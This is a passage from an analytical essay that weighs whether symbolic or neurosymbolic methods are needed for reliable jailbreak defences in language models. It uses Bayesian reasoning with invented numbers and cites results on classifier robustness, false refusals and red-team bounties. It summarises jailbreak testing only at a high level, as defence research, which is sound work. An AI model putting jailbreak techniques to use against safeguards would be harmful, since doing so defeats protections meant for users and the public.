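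Marcus can fairly answer the charge that he changed his position once language models improved, because he wrote in 2018 that deep learning should be "one tool among many". He has also consistently welcomed the newer systems. When someone on X asked why he considered it a failure that AI companies now use neurosymbolic tools, Marcus replied that he didn't, and cited his essay on Anthropic's coding agent, "The biggest advance in AI since the LLM".

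Even under the broad definition, researchers can test a symbolic component by running the same model with and without it, as in the Grok 4 chart. For jailbreaks, they could add a logic layer to a well-defended model and repeat the same attacks to see whether the layer helps. This test could not settle whether "neurosymbolic AI" explains the progress since 2023, because almost any deployed system would count as an example.

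### Necessary, helpful or useless

Suppose that the narrow definition is right and the progress was neural. How much this says about the skeptics' remedy depends on which claim it is evidence against:

- Symbolic methods are **necessary**: nobody can make jailbreaks much harder without them.
- Symbolic methods are **helpful**: neural methods can make jailbreaks much harder, but adding symbolic ones would work better.
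- Symbolic methods are **useless**: adding them to neural defences brings no improvement.

Bayes' theorem describes how evidence should change the probability of each claim. The new probability of a claim H after evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

where P(H) is the probability before the evidence, P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E) is the average of those chances over all the claims, weighted by their earlier probabilities. The numbers below are invented for illustration. They start with each claim equally likely, and the evidence is that jailbreaks became much harder through neural methods.

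| Claim | Probability before | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 33% | 0.1 | 8% |
| Helpful | 33% | 0.5 | 42% |
| Useless | 33% | 0.6 | 50% |

Necessity loses most of its support, because neural progress of this size would be surprising if necessity were true. The chance of seeing such progress would then be 0.1 rather than zero, because the tests might overstate it. The probabilities of the other two claims stay close together. If companies were going to work mainly on neural methods anyway, they would probably have made neural progress whether or not symbolic methods could have helped.

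The result depends on what symbolic methods are said to be necessary for. Marcus usually writes about reliability, which is a higher standard than making jailbreaks much harder. Someone who thinks neural methods can achieve a lot but never become reliable would not find the record very surprising. If the evidence has a 0.4 chance under that person's claim, instead of 0.1, the claim's probability falls only from 33% to 27%. The record therefore counts strongly against the claim that neural methods could not make much progress, but only weakly against the claim that they will never be reliable.

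More neural progress at the same companies would do little to show whether the skeptics' remedies are helpful or useless. If the companies keep putting their effort into the same methods, each new success will have much the same explanation as the last.

### The argument from unequal investment

The skeptics' best reply is that hardly anyone has given their remedy a serious try. A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that neural and symbolic research are equally productive, and that companies put 95% of their effort into neural research. The chance that five independent advances all turn out to be neural is

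0.95⁵ = 77%

If a field had split its effort equally between the two approaches, the chance of all five successes being neural would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Such a run would be strong evidence in that field, but it would be expected in a field that had backed only neural methods.

Several sources suggest the imbalance is real. Marcus quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote in *Empire of AI* that funding for AI development has grown "almost exclusively in the pure connectionist direction", meaning towards neural networks. In July 2024, Marcus complained that the big companies were all building larger language models, with "hardly any investment in anything else".

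The resources behind published defences support the same conclusion. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 hours of chip time. Anthropic invited 405 people to its first bounty programme and paid $95,000. None of the logic-based content guardrails described earlier was tested on anything like this scale. This evidence is indirect because it compares a few projects, not total spending on each kind of defence.

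Some wealthy companies also support symbolic methods. Scientific American reported that IBM is backing neurosymbolic techniques as a route to human-level AI. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, two mathematics systems that Marcus counts among the best examples of hybrids, and Google researchers helped design CaMeL. Google, at least, has people who know how to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

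Defenders of neural methods can reply that companies invested in neural defences because they expected them to work better, so the imbalance is itself some evidence against the alternative. A company that can lose weeks of sales of its model over a reported jailbreak has a strong reason to try anything that might prevent the next one. A first experiment would not need a huge budget, since PL-Guard ran on a model with only 14 billion parameters. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, known for the "bitter lesson", the argument that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, would probably agree. He told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

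A skeptic can answer that researchers' expectations don't show how symbolic AI would perform in tests, and that their opinions of it have had other causes too. Marcus recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said investing in classical AI would be "a disaster". Neural networks were unfashionable for long periods before they succeeded, so a lack of interest in an idea is weak evidence that it is bad.

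Even with more money, researchers would still have to solve the grounding problem. Marcus praised AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry in 2024, but he called it "a kind of cheat" that people had translated the Olympiad questions into formal mathematics by hand. A guardrail has to translate every request automatically, and some users will try to make the translation fail. The skeptics' favourite success therefore did not automate the step that a jailbreak defence depends on most.

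Success elsewhere shows only that symbolic methods are useful for some tasks. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a robotics experiment in which a hybrid system completed 95% of tasks with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best neural system. The hybrid also completed 78% of tasks with four blocks, which it had not encountered before, while the neural systems completed none. The result fits the skeptics' argument about unfamiliar situations very well. But the rules for stacking blocks are easy to state exactly, and nobody was trying to mislead the robot.

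### Does partial progress contradict the forecast?

In the same July 2024 essay, Marcus wrote that the reliability failings of generative AI "can never be solved", and that people could always find new variations on a problem that any given system would get wrong. A defence that takes experts seven hours to break, up from ten minutes, does not contradict this. Developers do not dispute it for jailbreaks either. Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, and Sharma and colleagues expected continued testing to reveal new weaknesses. Since both sides expect more jailbreaks, the discovery of another one would be poor evidence of who was right.

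The skeptics' diagnosis is easier to test than their forecast. If networks are dependable only near their training examples, new kinds of attack should defeat them. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts, made with techniques and text changes they had not used to vary the training data. The classifiers for chemical weapons blocked about 95% of such attempts, so the protection extended well beyond the methods used in training.

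A skeptic could say that the new attacks still resembled the old ones. That may be true, but somebody has to say in advance how different an attack must be to count as new. In Marcus's 1997 experiment, the boundary between even and odd numbers was obvious. Nobody has an equally clear measure of distance between jailbreaks. If an attack counts as familiar whenever the classifier stops it, no result could contradict the skeptics' diagnosis.

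The same classifiers' mistakes on harmless questions are evidence for the skeptics' side. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% of those in a much harder graduate-level test, apparently because they were bad at telling advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that this weakness comes at least partly from limited ability.

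### What would refute it

Belle and Marcus consider neurosymbolic methods probably necessary for progress in AI but not sufficient, so the failure of a particular hybrid would not count against them. Only a reliable system that does without symbolic methods would refute them. A very strict standard of reliability would make it almost impossible for any system to qualify, and so would a very broad definition of "symbolic".

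Testing alone can never show that a defence is reliable if "reliable" means a guarantee for every possible prompt. By the rule of three, it takes about three million attempts without a success to be 95% confident that an attack works less than once in a million tries, and the result applies only to attackers like those in the test. No neural defence could demonstrate reliability in this strict sense, and neither could a hybrid that relies on a language model to read the prompt.

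Marcus has made forecasts that are easier to check. In the July 2024 essay, he also predicted that the generative AI bubble would begin to burst within 12 months. A year later he described Grok 4 as perhaps the most expensive model in history. But he has not said what result would change his mind about reliability.

For a fair test on jailbreaks, both sides would have to agree beforehand on terms such as a budget for expert attackers, a maximum rate of false refusals and a period of, say, a year. If no one found a universal jailbreak for a safeguard without formal inference in that time, the skeptics would give up the claim that formal inference is necessary to meet that standard. To test whether symbolic methods help, the skeptics could predict that removing the logic from a hybrid would at least double its attack success rate while false refusals stayed the same. PL-Guard's comparison with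 a language-model judge came closest to this, but the two had different rates of false refusals.
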